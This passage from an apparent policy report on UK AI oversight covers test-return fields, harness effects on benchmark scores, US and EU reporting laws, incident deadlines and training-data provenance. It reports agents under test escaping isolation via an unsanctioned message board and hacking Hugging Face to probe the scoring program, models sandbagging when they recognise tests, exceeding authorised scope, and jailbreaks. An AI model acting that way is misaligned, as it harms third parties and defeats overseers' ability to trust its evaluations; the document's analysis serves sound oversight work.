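The interval therefore runs from about 11% to 60%. If the company's policy calls for stronger safeguards above a 20% success rate, ten attempts cannot show whether the model exceeds that threshold. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the interval would narrow to between 22% and 40%, entirely above the threshold. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and cannot correct for an unrepresentative test. An earlier METR report, on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, shows how to present such a result by giving a range of 75 to 350 minutes along with the estimate of 162 minutes.

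The number of attempts also matters because an attacker can often try again. A model that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts would succeed at least once in ten tries about 97% of the time. An official therefore needs to know whether "success" means success on a single attempt or on at least one of several.

Scores also depend on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player must work out without instructions. A program called a harness passes the game to the model, carries out its moves and controls what information the model keeps between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, in which the model carries forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long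 conversations. Testing with the Provider Adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that the harness affected scores more than the model's reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter. TNW also reported that many outlets, including TNW itself, had published a misleading comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, the Standard one. On the same harness, Astra scored about eight times as high as Sol, rather than the nearly thirteen times that the comparison suggested. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations greatly raised Sol's scores.

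Both of Astra's scores are valid. The Standard harness score is suited to comparing companies, while the Provider Adapter score is closer to what a customer could get from the model with OpenAI's software. An official worried about misuse needs the Provider Adapter score, because an attacker will look for the settings that work best. A code should require both a score under common conditions and the developer's best score.

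Safeguards can distort a comparison in the same way. When OpenAI announced Astra, it described a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task exceeds its authorised scope. Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra 0% of the time. It is unclear from the comparison whether Astra had its safeguards on. If it did, some of the improvement may have come from filters that a determined user could get around. A result of 0% also needs to be reported with the number of attempts, because the Wilson interval extends to 16% after 20 attempts with no failures but ends below 0.4% after 1,000.

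### The fields of a test return

A usable return needs a separate entry for every test, with the same fields each time. The example developer's entry for its network test might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Version saved on 2 March; the release version will have two more weeks of safety training |
| Safeguards | Filters off; model further trained to refuse less often |
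| Tools | Command line and browser, with no connection to the internet |
| Attempts | 10, each with a limit of 8 hours and 5 million tokens |
| Effort to draw out capability | Two engineers for three weeks; best of six sets of instructions |
| Scoring rule | Model must retrieve the file by breaking in; cheating counts as failure |
| Result | 3 successes, 3 failures, 4 cheating attempts; 95% interval 11% to 60% |
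| Failed and abandoned tests | Two earlier attempts lost to a server fault; one harder test dropped after the model succeeded twice in four attempts |
| Threshold | Stronger safeguards above 20%, set before testing began |
| Decision | Treat the model as above the threshold and release it only with filters on |

The fields on model version and safeguards prevent a company from testing one product and releasing another. In the example, the official can see that the tested version is less restricted than the release version, so the result indicates what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards. A second entry, from a test with the filters on, would show how much the filters protect.

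A developer that spends an afternoon on "elicitation", the effort to draw out a model's capabilities, will usually get lower scores than one that spends a month, and its model will look safer. The problem is worse if a model performs below its ability because it detects a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers to draw out a model's capabilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could. It also suggests that 20 working days are enough for most kinds of test. Hours spent are an imperfect measure of skill, but an official can use them to notice when one company spends far less time than the others.

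Failed and abandoned tests are easy to leave out because a company may have honest reasons for stopping them. But a developer that runs five versions of a test and reports only the lowest score is misleading, even if that score is accurate. In the example, the dropped test is the most worrying line in the return because the model succeeded in half its attempts at a harder task. The code should require at least one line for every test a developer starts on a covered risk, including the reason if the test was stopped.

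The last two fields connect the evidence to what the developer did. If the developer set its threshold at 20% before the test and raised it to 40% afterwards, an official should see both figures and the reason for the change.

### What existing rules require

The EU's rules come closest to this list. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the EU's code of practice as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act's binding rules. Companies that sign the code must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report containing "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". For each evaluation, the European Commission asks how the developer ran and scored it, how it drew out the model's capabilities, and how the results compare across versions and settings. The developer must also explain why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions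 that explanation would no longer hold.

The EU code also calls for at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples can easily miss cheating. If a model cheated in 5% of its attempts, they would include an example only about 23% of the time, whereas 100 samples would almost certainly include one. The word "relevant" also gives the developer some discretion, and the list does not expressly mention abandoned tests.

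The American state laws require much less detail. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer releasing a new frontier model must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also state how far outside evaluators were involved, but it need not give scores, test conditions or transcripts. The law includes a finding that not all developers' reporting is "consistent and sufficient", but requiring a summary does little to make their reports comparable.

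*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the governor signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* concludes that the two states now require identical transparency reports. Illinois followed on 6 July, when its governor signed SB 315, according to Digital Policy Alert. SB 315 adds only one requirement to the content of the report, that the summaries be machine-readable. Wilson Sonsini notes that neither California nor New York requires this. Machine-readable summaries let software compare many reports, but software cannot recover a score that a summary leaves out.

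| Rules | Test results at release | Internal use | Deadline for incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | All relevant results with methods, and at least five samples per evaluation, to the AI Office | No separate periodic report | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California SB 53 | Published summaries | Summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule set by the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
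| New York RAISE Act | Published summaries | Summary every three months, or on a schedule the regulator agrees | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Illinois SB 315 | Published summaries in machine-readable form | Summary every three months, or on a schedule the regulator agrees | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |

The details for Illinois come from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the Senate before the bill became law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the Act, like New York's, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois will also require an annual outside audit from 2028.

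The United States briefly had a federal duty closer to Kyle's idea. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to collect information from developers of very large models, including the results of tests in which people try to make a model misbehave. The department proposed quarterly filings in September 2024 but had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A duty set by an Act of Parliament would be harder for a new government to cancel.

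A company that already prepares an EU Model Report could reuse most of it for a British return. A company that has prepared only a Californian summary would have to send much more, but most of it would be records that a competent testing team already keeps.

### When the developer should file

Kyle proposed advance notice that would depend on a model's capability. A developer cannot know that capability before training, so the practical trigger is the planned amount of computation. Article 52 of the EU's AI Act works this way, requiring a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the systemic-risk threshold.

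There are no results to report at that stage, but the notice could list the planned tests, the thresholds and what the company will do if the model crosses them. This makes it harder for the company to choose convenient tests or move a threshold once the results are in. The example developer might file 30 days before its run. Even on 10,000 chips like Isambard-AI's, training would take about three and a half months, so the notice should also name points during the run when the company will do quick tests. The EU code already requires such tests, at intervals that can depend on time or on the amount of training completed.

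Requiring a return before internal use would close a gap in the American laws. A company that reports every three months could use a powerful model on its own computer systems for almost three months before telling the regulator. Internal use can be dangerous because employees often give a new model access to code and tools before its safeguards are complete. SCL reports that the committee of MPs wants safeguards to apply during development as well as after deployment. Developers would reasonably object that they save many versions of a model during training and cannot file a return for each one. Requiring a short return before a model is first used outside its test environment, and another when a later version is clearly more capable, would avoid most of that burden.

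The developer should file the full return before release. Under the EU code, the AI Office must have access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can have up to 15 more working days, provided that it sends an interim report first. Officials could therefore receive the detailed results after the model's release. For British officials to read the return first, a British code would need a waiting period. Ten working days might be a reasonable start, with a short update on release day for tests that finished late. Even that is a significant delay in a market where companies release rival models within days of each other, and it is too short for officials to run a full set of their own tests.

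A material change should trigger a new return, as the committee of MPs also recommends, but such a change is hard to define. A definition based on changes to the parameters would miss what happened on ARC-AGI-3, where the same model did far better after a change in the software around it. The European Commission's examples include further training, new tools and more computation during use. In the EU, a company that deliberately makes such a change to a model on the market must update its report before releasing the changed version. It must also update the report on its most capable models every six months, with some exceptions. Developers change popular models often, so a British code might also require a new return when a change moves the score on any required test outside the confidence interval in the last return.

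### Incidents and the Medicare portal

An incident report quickly becomes less useful, so the choice of deadline matters, as the Medicare case shows. OpenAI learned in August 2026 of access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later. A 72-hour deadline would have expired before then, as would the EU code's five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach. California's 15-day deadline would have expired only if OpenAI had learned of the access before 26 August.

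However, a deadline applies only if the event counts as an incident. California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers theft of or tampering with a model's parameters, or loss of control of a model, if either causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which in these laws means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Accessing a government portal without hurting anyone would probably meet none of these conditions, so no deadline would apply. The EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits such an event better.

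California's reporting deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, and a company could argue that it discovers nothing until its investigation ends. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) starts the 72 hours no later than when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Britain should copy the New York wording. It should also require the company to tell the affected system's owner, since a report to a regulator in London would not by itself have helped officials in Canberra.

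The EU code sensibly allows for the incomplete reports that a short deadline produces. The first report covers the basic facts: when the incident happened, who suffered harm, which model was involved and what the company is doing about it. The company can note anything it does not yet know. It must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report, including an analysis of the cause, within 60 days of resolving it.

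The committee of MPs also saw the lack of mandatory near-miss reporting as a weakness. The EU code defines a near miss as one where a serious incident could have happened but did not. That definition might cover thousands of blocked actions a day at a company whose models work unattended, and officials would learn little from a separate report on each. A monthly count by type would be more useful, with a full report only when a safeguard failed and luck prevented the harm.

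### Whether prescribed tests go stale

A list of tests written into law would soon be out of date. Once Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness, the test could not measure further improvement in that harness. Similarly, the estimate of over 270 hours for Sol was far beyond the range that METR's tasks could measure reliably. Developers can also train models on material that resembles a known test, which raises the score more than the underlying ability. They have a strong incentive to do this if a good score brings lighter regulation.

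The EU code avoids the problem by naming very few tests. It requires methods that are "at least state-of-the-art" and lets developers choose them. This keeps the requirement current, but two companies can meet it with tests that nobody can compare, and a company can argue for the test that suits its model. When testing methods improve enough to cast doubt on an earlier assessment, the developer must update its Model Report, but the developer also has to recognise that the methods have improved that much.

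Old tests still have some uses. A score near 100% on a test of dangerous ability shows that the model has that ability, though not what more it can do. Easy tests can also identify models that need less attention. The EU code lets a developer skip some duties for a new model if it scores no higher than an already assessed model on the relevant benchmarks and the developer has no other reason to think it more dangerous.

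A British code could therefore set a few common tests and require each developer to add its own best tests for the same risks. When officials replace a common test, developers should run both the old and new versions on at least one model. Suppose the example developer's model scores 96% on the old network test and 35% on a harder replacement, and its next model scores 97% on the old test and 60% on the new one. Officials who had only the old test's scores would see almost no change.

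## Checking the test results independently

A developer can complete a test return honestly and still mislead the officials who read it. Its staff may leave out a test they consider unimportant, or stop too soon when trying to draw out a model's abilities. The developer may also be misled itself, because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in use, or the simulated systems around it may not work as the testers intended.

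### When a model recognises the test

Tests often look unlike ordinary work. For example, a test may have unusually tidy instructions, a fictional company and a valuable file with an obvious name. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could tell a random test from a random piece of real use about 83% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and people scored 92%. Newer models are probably better at this.

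Suppose the example developer's model can break into the simulated network in 40% of attempts, but recognises the test half the time and then fails on purpose. The measured success rate will be 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. The developer's policy requires stronger safeguards only above 20%, so the developer would release the model with ordinary ones. More attempts would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong figure.

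Tests of behaviour are even more vulnerable to this problem, since a model needs no special skill to stay within its task during a test. Testers can build tests from real tasks, or compare the results with how the model behaves once customers use it. They can also train the model briefly on correct solutions, which may reveal an ability it has withheld. None of these methods can prove that testers have found everything a model can do.

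### Five checks and the access they need

The easiest check requires only the return and the notice the developer filed before training. An official can read them for planned tests that have no result and for figures that cannot be right, such as a success rate of 34% from ten attempts. This will not expose a false figure that is consistent with all the others.

Officials can find wrong results by rerunning some of the tests. To do this, they need the exact version of the model that the developer tested, the same settings and the test materials. Suppose a developer submits results from 40 tests and four of the results are wrong. If officials rerun five tests picked at random, they have a 43% chance of picking at least one of the four. Rerunning ten raises the chance to 70%, and rerunning 20 raises it to 95%.

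Officials rerunning a test need enough attempts to tell an error in the return from chance. If the return gives a success rate of 10% and the officials get three successes in ten attempts, the return may still be right, because a model with a true rate of 10% would do at least that well about 7% of the time. If the test itself is badly designed, rerunning it will reproduce the bad result.

Officials can run tests the developer has never seen, which helps when an existing test is bad or the developer has trained its model to pass it. They need the model with its filters off, permission to train it further, and several weeks. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can record the questions, so officials should assume that each test will work only once. Running the model on government computers would prevent this, but developers will resist handing over the parameters, which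 are their most valuable asset. Unseen tests can still miss an ability that nobody thought to test, and a model may detect that it is being tested.

Logs record what happened during the developer's own tests, including attempts it abandoned. Officials need the transcripts, the record of network traffic and enough technical help to search them. A dishonest company could edit the logs before handing them over. To guard against this, the code could require developers to send the regulator a hash of each log as soon as a test ends. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and changing one character of the file produces a different string. The regulator could later confirm that nobody had altered the log since then, without needing to see its contents earlier. Events that the developer's software never recorded would still be missing.

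Staff may know about those events, or why a manager stopped a test. Officials need a legal power to question staff in private, and staff need protection from their employer. SCL reports that former employees told MPs about contractual restrictions and financial disincentives that can discourage people from raising concerns. British employment law already protects workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing to an official body on a prescribed list, and voids any contract term that would stop them. A code could add its regulator to that list.

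That would do less for people employed in California, where much of the testing takes place. SB 53 protects safety staff there who go to the state's attorney general or a federal authority, but not those who go to a British regulator. Britain could allow developers to supply British users only if they do not punish staff anywhere for answering the regulator's questions. This condition would be hard to enforce against a company that found a pretext for dismissing someone.

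New York's City Council is considering a proposal to give whistleblowers part of any fine on a company that breaks the law, according to the Associated Press' *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026). The fines would have to be large to persuade people to come forward. Ten percent of a £1 million fine is £100,000, and an early employee of an AI company may stand to lose shares worth far more. Whistleblowers can also be mistaken or have seen only part of what happened, so a regulator should treat a tip as a reason to examine the logs, not as a finding.

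### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. The agents should have been isolated, but they communicated through an unsanctioned message board and hacked Hugging Face, according to *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee to the AI minister. ITPro reports that they reached Hugging Face's production database.

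OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents had probably been responsible until 20 July. If OpenAI had been required to send the British government its test results on 14 July, it could have reported the agents' scores in good faith and described the test environment as isolated, and officials would have learned nothing about the attack.

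METR published an outside investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to METR, the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring program worked, and less at stealing the answers. Agents looking for the scoring program had evidently recognised that they were in a test. Their scores would also be hard to interpret, because they had stopped doing the exercise the testers designed.

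Rerunning the test with one agent would probably have missed the problem, since the attack depended on hundreds of agents exchanging messages. Interviewing staff before 20 July would have missed it too. The best chance of catching it was to monitor the network traffic and the agents' messages during the test. Reading 70,000 messages at one a minute would take a person about 29 working weeks, so software would have to do the first pass, and it can also miss things.

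That same month, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad set of evaluations and its work with a range of external testers. But an outside tester who receives only a model can measure its abilities well and still learn nothing about the security of the developer's test environment. A code should require the developer to show that this environment is secure before testing a dangerous ability, and should let outsiders inspect it.

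Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about the attack on 4 September. She asked what reporting rules applied and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In October the government said it would look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro that a reporting duty might apply only to the victims, meaning operators of essential services. In this case the victim had already disclosed the attack, and OpenAI held the information officials lacked.

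### What the AI Security Institute has been able to test

Every check beyond reading the return depends on access, which British officials have so far had to request. Six months after the Bletchley Park agreement, MPs found that the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) had failed to get access to some models before release, as Research Professional News reported in *MPs express “major concern” that institute cannot access developers’ future AI models*. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the MPs wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access and publish its reasons.

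Ministers have since avoided naming companies. In a parliamentary question in January 2026, they were asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had let the Institute test their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan answered that the government does not give a "running commentary" on models under test (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In May a minister told the Commons that the Institute had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models. By August Narayan was claiming access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. Both statements may be true, but "engaged" could mean a meeting, and neither minister said how long the testers had or whether the filters were off.

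Access has improved since 2024, and the Institute has done useful work with it. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* describes the Institute's report of December 2025, which drew on two years of research. The Institute's testers got around the safeguards of every system they tried, but the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive models. A universal jailbreak is a technique that defeats a model's safety rules across many kinds of request. A single company's test return could not have shown that trend across the industry.

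No one is obliged to fix a weakness that testing finds. In a Lords exchange of 16 June 2026, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister confirmed that the Institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before release. A peer said that the Institute had found ways around the models' safeguards, including some that might yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released them anyway. He asked for a power to delay such launches. The minister repeated that the Institute had tested the models and said it had advised British companies, but she did not address his claim about the release.

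If the peer was right, there is a strong case for a power to delay releases, but the conditions for using it would need careful drafting. The Institute has got past the safeguards of every system it has tried, so a rule against releasing any model with a known bypass would have blocked them all. A workable rule would have to consider how much effort the bypass takes and how much harm it allows. By the time of the exchange, the American government had used existing powers to make Anthropic withdraw both models. Another peer attributed the withdrawal to security flaws.

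The American government can also cut off British testers' access to models. The Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records its chair, Liam Byrne, saying in July that the United States had delayed British access to certain advanced models in the preceding weeks. This reportedly happened again that autumn, before the Institute regained access. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that October's new round of tests followed work with both the developers and the American government.

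On 13 October Byrne's committee questioned four former employees of AI companies, then representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and finally senior officials. Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) reports that the companies disagreed about the need for a law. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic wanted mandatory rules. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI also wanted some mandatory rules, starting with incident reports. Google DeepMind's witness would not endorse a legal framework and said the company was prioritising standards. Meta's witness welcomed Britain's reliance on existing sector regulators.

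Duff Gordon had good evidence that a company can act on its own test results. OpenAI had just cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, he said, "it didn't refuse enough" (LBC, *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*). The decision probably cost OpenAI a lot of money. But outsiders cannot tell from the cancellation whether OpenAI had released earlier models with similar results.

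OpenAI and Anthropic also told the MPs that they would act on convincing evidence of danger from the Institute or the intelligence agencies. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* notes that a developer cannot always switch off a model that another company hosts, so checking before release is safer. The promise also left open who decides whether evidence is convincing. Eight days earlier, the speaker of New York's City Council had asked companies to commit, under oath, not to release a model that failed a test by evaluators they had not chosen. OpenAI's representative replied that the company would not release models it did not itself consider safe, according to ABC Color's *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad ante el Concejo* (2026).

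The Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, said that it does not certify, approve or reject models, and that it could not stop a company from releasing one the Institute thought dangerous. Cat Little, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, agreed that the British system was voluntary for now.

### The recommendations of "Guardrails for Growth"

Byrne's committee published *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe* in November 2026. Ministers normally reply to such a report within two months, so an answer would be due in January 2027. SCL's summary lists ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including no legal powers to access models, no independent verification of developers' safety claims, and no mandatory safety assessments before companies deploy high-risk systems.

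The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators "meaningful access". A new regulator, separate from the Institute, could require independent verification, pause risky training or tests, and delay or prohibit a release.

This goes well beyond Kyle's proposed duty to share test results, because officials could find out for themselves and then act, rather than just receive the developer's own findings. In a dispute, the developer would have to produce the evidence for its claim, which is sensible because it has the model, the logs and the staff. The committee agrees on the power to intervene with the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, which says regulators cannot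 test AI systems before release or block those that pose unacceptable risks.

The code would need to define "meaningful access". Otherwise, each developer would supply its own definition, and a company that offered two days with the public chatbot could claim to have complied. At a minimum, the definition should include access for a fixed number of days to the release version of the model and a version with the filters off, the right to train the model further, and the logs of the developer's tests.

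The report makes ministers responsible for deciding which risks are acceptable, the Institute for supplying evidence, and the regulator for enforcing the decision. Without a limit set in advance, evaluators can report that a model succeeds in 30% of attempts but have no basis for saying whether that is too high. Setting a limit will be difficult. Google's representative told the New York council that there was no rigorous scientific basis for putting precise probabilities on some catastrophic risks. Ministers could still set limits on models' measured abilities, as companies already do in their own policies.

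### Who should do the checking

A state institute has no commercial interest in the result. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the annual budget of the AI Security Institute at about £66 million and counts more than 100 technical staff, many of whom took a pay cut to join. Its American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth as much, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But the Institute relies on the goodwill of the companies it tests, so it has a reason to be tactful. Its staff also work under strict non-disclosure agreements, so any whistleblowing channel should be open to them too.

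Public bodies can escape scrutiny too. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that the Institute had gone almost two months without confirming a meeting his committee had requested. Onwurah's letter raised a conflict of interest at another public body, ARIA, which funds research, much of it on AI. Its chair, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to stay on as chair.

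Private auditors could add people and expertise, but their independence depends on who appoints and pays them. Adjei points out in *Trump is trusting Big Tech to protect us from AI disasters* that under the White House accord six American technology companies signed in September 2026, the companies choose their own auditors and their own boards review the findings. The accord is voluntary and sets no consequences for falling short. An auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to avoid damaging findings, and the public might never see any that are made.

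Clause 5 of the Holmes Bill is better on this point because the AI Authority would accredit the auditors. The "processes and systems" open to them should include the test environment, but the phrase may not cover running the model. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would make AI auditors join a state register before doing audits that state law requires. A register helps people complain about a bad auditor, but being on it does not show that an auditor can test a frontier model. In Illinois, a developer could release several models between annual audits.

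Embedded evaluators would work inside the company throughout development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed them in September 2026. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* says that the principles for legislation he set out in November included independent evaluators. Embedded evaluators could see abandoned tests and badly secured environments that a visiting auditor would miss. One with access to the network records might have noticed the attack on Hugging Face before OpenAI did. But evaluators who work alongside the developer's staff for a year may adopt their assumptions, and a company that can remove evaluators at will has considerable influence over them. The regulator should choose and pay the evaluators and move them between companies.

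The Institute could afford the computing for these checks. ARC Prize spent roughly $20,000 on each of its runs of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, rerunning all 40 tests in the example developer's return would cost $800,000, or about 1% of the Institute's annual budget. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* warns that expensive independent testing favours companies rich enough to absorb the cost. That would matter more if the duty covered small companies. A code limited to frontier developers could charge those developers a levy.

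Skilled evaluators are scarcer than money. Placing four at each of five companies would take 20 people, nearly a fifth of the Institute's technical staff, and the companies compete to hire the same people. The Institute should therefore keep for itself the unseen tests of the most dangerous abilities, which may draw on secret information about weapons. Auditors appointed by the regulator could read the returns, rerun a sample of ordinary tests and inspect the logs. If there are too few evaluators to place in every company, the regulator should start with those that run large numbers of agents before release, because a check on the finished model comes too late to prevent an accident during testing.

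## Compiling the record of third-party training data

Nobody can recover a full list of sources from a finished model, so the developer has to build its training data record while it collects the data. Clause 5 of the Holmes Bill does not specify the form of the record, and what a developer can record depends on how it assembles its training data.

### How a corpus loses its sources

The example developer's 15 trillion tokens come from five kinds of source. Ten trillion come from a web crawl, 0.8 trillion from licensed news and books, 1.5 trillion from computer code, and 0.7 trillion from users of the company's products. The other 2 trillion are synthetic data, meaning text that a model generated.

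A crawler is a program that downloads a web page, saves it with its address and the date, and follows its links to more pages. Many developers also use the archives of Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes copies of billions of pages. Provenance records are most complete at this stage, because every page still has an address and a date.

Software then extracts the main text from each page. This removes menus and advertisements, and often the author's name, the copyright notice and any link to a licence. Filters discard spam, badly written pages and pages in unwanted languages. Suppose the example developer downloads 60 billion pages and its filters leave 20 billion. The company has copied all 60 billion, but a record of the data "used in that training" might leave out the 40 billion it discarded, even though copyright law restricts the copying itself.

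Deduplication probably loses more information about where pages came from than any other step. The software breaks each page into short overlapping runs of words, treats pages that share most of those runs as copies, and keeps only one. This reduces the example developer's 20 billion pages to 9 billion. If a newspaper article also appeared on 30 other sites, the software may keep a blog's copy and delete the newspaper's. The record will then list the blog, and a newspaper that searches for its own address will find nothing. The developer can easily prevent this by keeping the addresses of the deleted copies.

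Finally, software turns the text into tokens and joins documents into long sequences for training. Unless the developer keeps an index, it can no longer tell which documents went into which sequence.

Datasets from other organisations may arrive without a record of their provenance. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023, found that popular hosting sites gave no licence for over 70% of them and often gave the wrong licence for others. Even with a dataset's correct name, an author may be unable to tell whether it includes their work. Books3 contained nearly 200,000 pirated books, but most authors learned whether theirs were among them only when *The Atlantic* published a searchable index.

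### From a description to the data itself

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts disclosure by what the developer has to produce. The table applies these categories to a novelist who wants to know about her book.

| Disclosure | What the developer provides | What the novelist could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset information | A description of the data's size, sources and processing | That the data includes books |
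| Supply-chain information | Who supplied the data, when, and under what licence or contract | Whether the developer has a contract with her publisher |
| Membership query | A yes or no answer about a particular item | Whether her book is in the data |
| Subset access | Samples or some of the datasets | Whether her book is in the part she can see |
| Full access | All the data | Whether her book is there, in which edition and how often |

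Even with full access, she could not tell whether anyone had given permission, because a licensed copy of a book has the same text as a pirated one. A code on consent therefore needs both the membership query, to establish that the developer used a work, and the supply-chain information, to establish the terms of that use.

Current laws do not require this combination. Shen and colleagues use the term "specification gap" for the difference between a law's aim and the disclosure it requires. They argue that if a law aims to protect copyright, the minimum useful disclosure is a membership query, and they found no current policy that requires one. They also describe an enforcement gap, between what a law requires and what is enforced, and an impact gap, between publishing information and changing how developers behave.

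### What the EU, California and China require

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, using a six-page template that the Commission's AI Office issued in July 2025. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template as covering general information about the model, a list of data sources, and how the provider processed the data. The list has separate parts for public datasets, private datasets, web crawls, user data, synthetic data and anything else.

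For crawled data, the provider must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content it took from them. Small and medium-sized companies need only list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If the example developer's crawl covered 30 million domains, its list would contain 3 million. The list would almost certainly include a national newspaper's site, but probably not a novelist's 20-page personal website. The novelist also would not learn from it whether a pirated copy of her book had come from one of the listed sites.

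The template requires much less detail about licensed data. A provider must say whether it has commercial licences and for what kinds of content, but it does not have to name the licensors. This protects commercial terms, but it makes the summary least informative about the material for which the provider could most easily prove permission.

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics that developers must cover on their websites, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, whether it contains copyright material, and when it was collected. The law exempts some systems used for security, aviation and national defence, but has no exemption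 for small companies.

California lawmakers weakened the requirement before passing it. According to Shen and colleagues, the lawmakers replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary", let developers give ranges instead of exact sizes, and limited the requirement to generative AI. Industry groups had argued that the original terms were vague and would force developers to reveal trade secrets.

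China instead concentrates on the paperwork behind each source. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to use data from lawful sources and respect intellectual property rights. Services offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator. The technical requirements for these assessments, which became a national standard in 2025, include a licence for an open-source dataset, collection records for the company's own crawl, a valid contract for a purchased dataset, and proof of authorisation for user data. They also prohibit developers from collecting pages whose owners have forbidden it.

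This supply-chain information is closer to what is needed for clause 5 than anything in the European or Californian summaries. But companies give it to the state, which publishes the names of registered services without their data documents. The standard recommends but does not require that companies let outsiders ask how they have used particular material. Chinese novelists may therefore know no more than Californian ones about how companies have used their work.

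### The Lords amendments of 2025

In January 2025 the House of Lords voted by 145 to 126 for amendments to the Data (Use and Access) Bill that would have given British creators much more. The amendments, from Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer and film director, would have required ministers to make regulations obliging developers to disclose the addresses their crawlers had visited, the provenance of their training data, and information that could identify individual works. An author could have searched such a list herself, so it would have served much the same purpose as a membership query.

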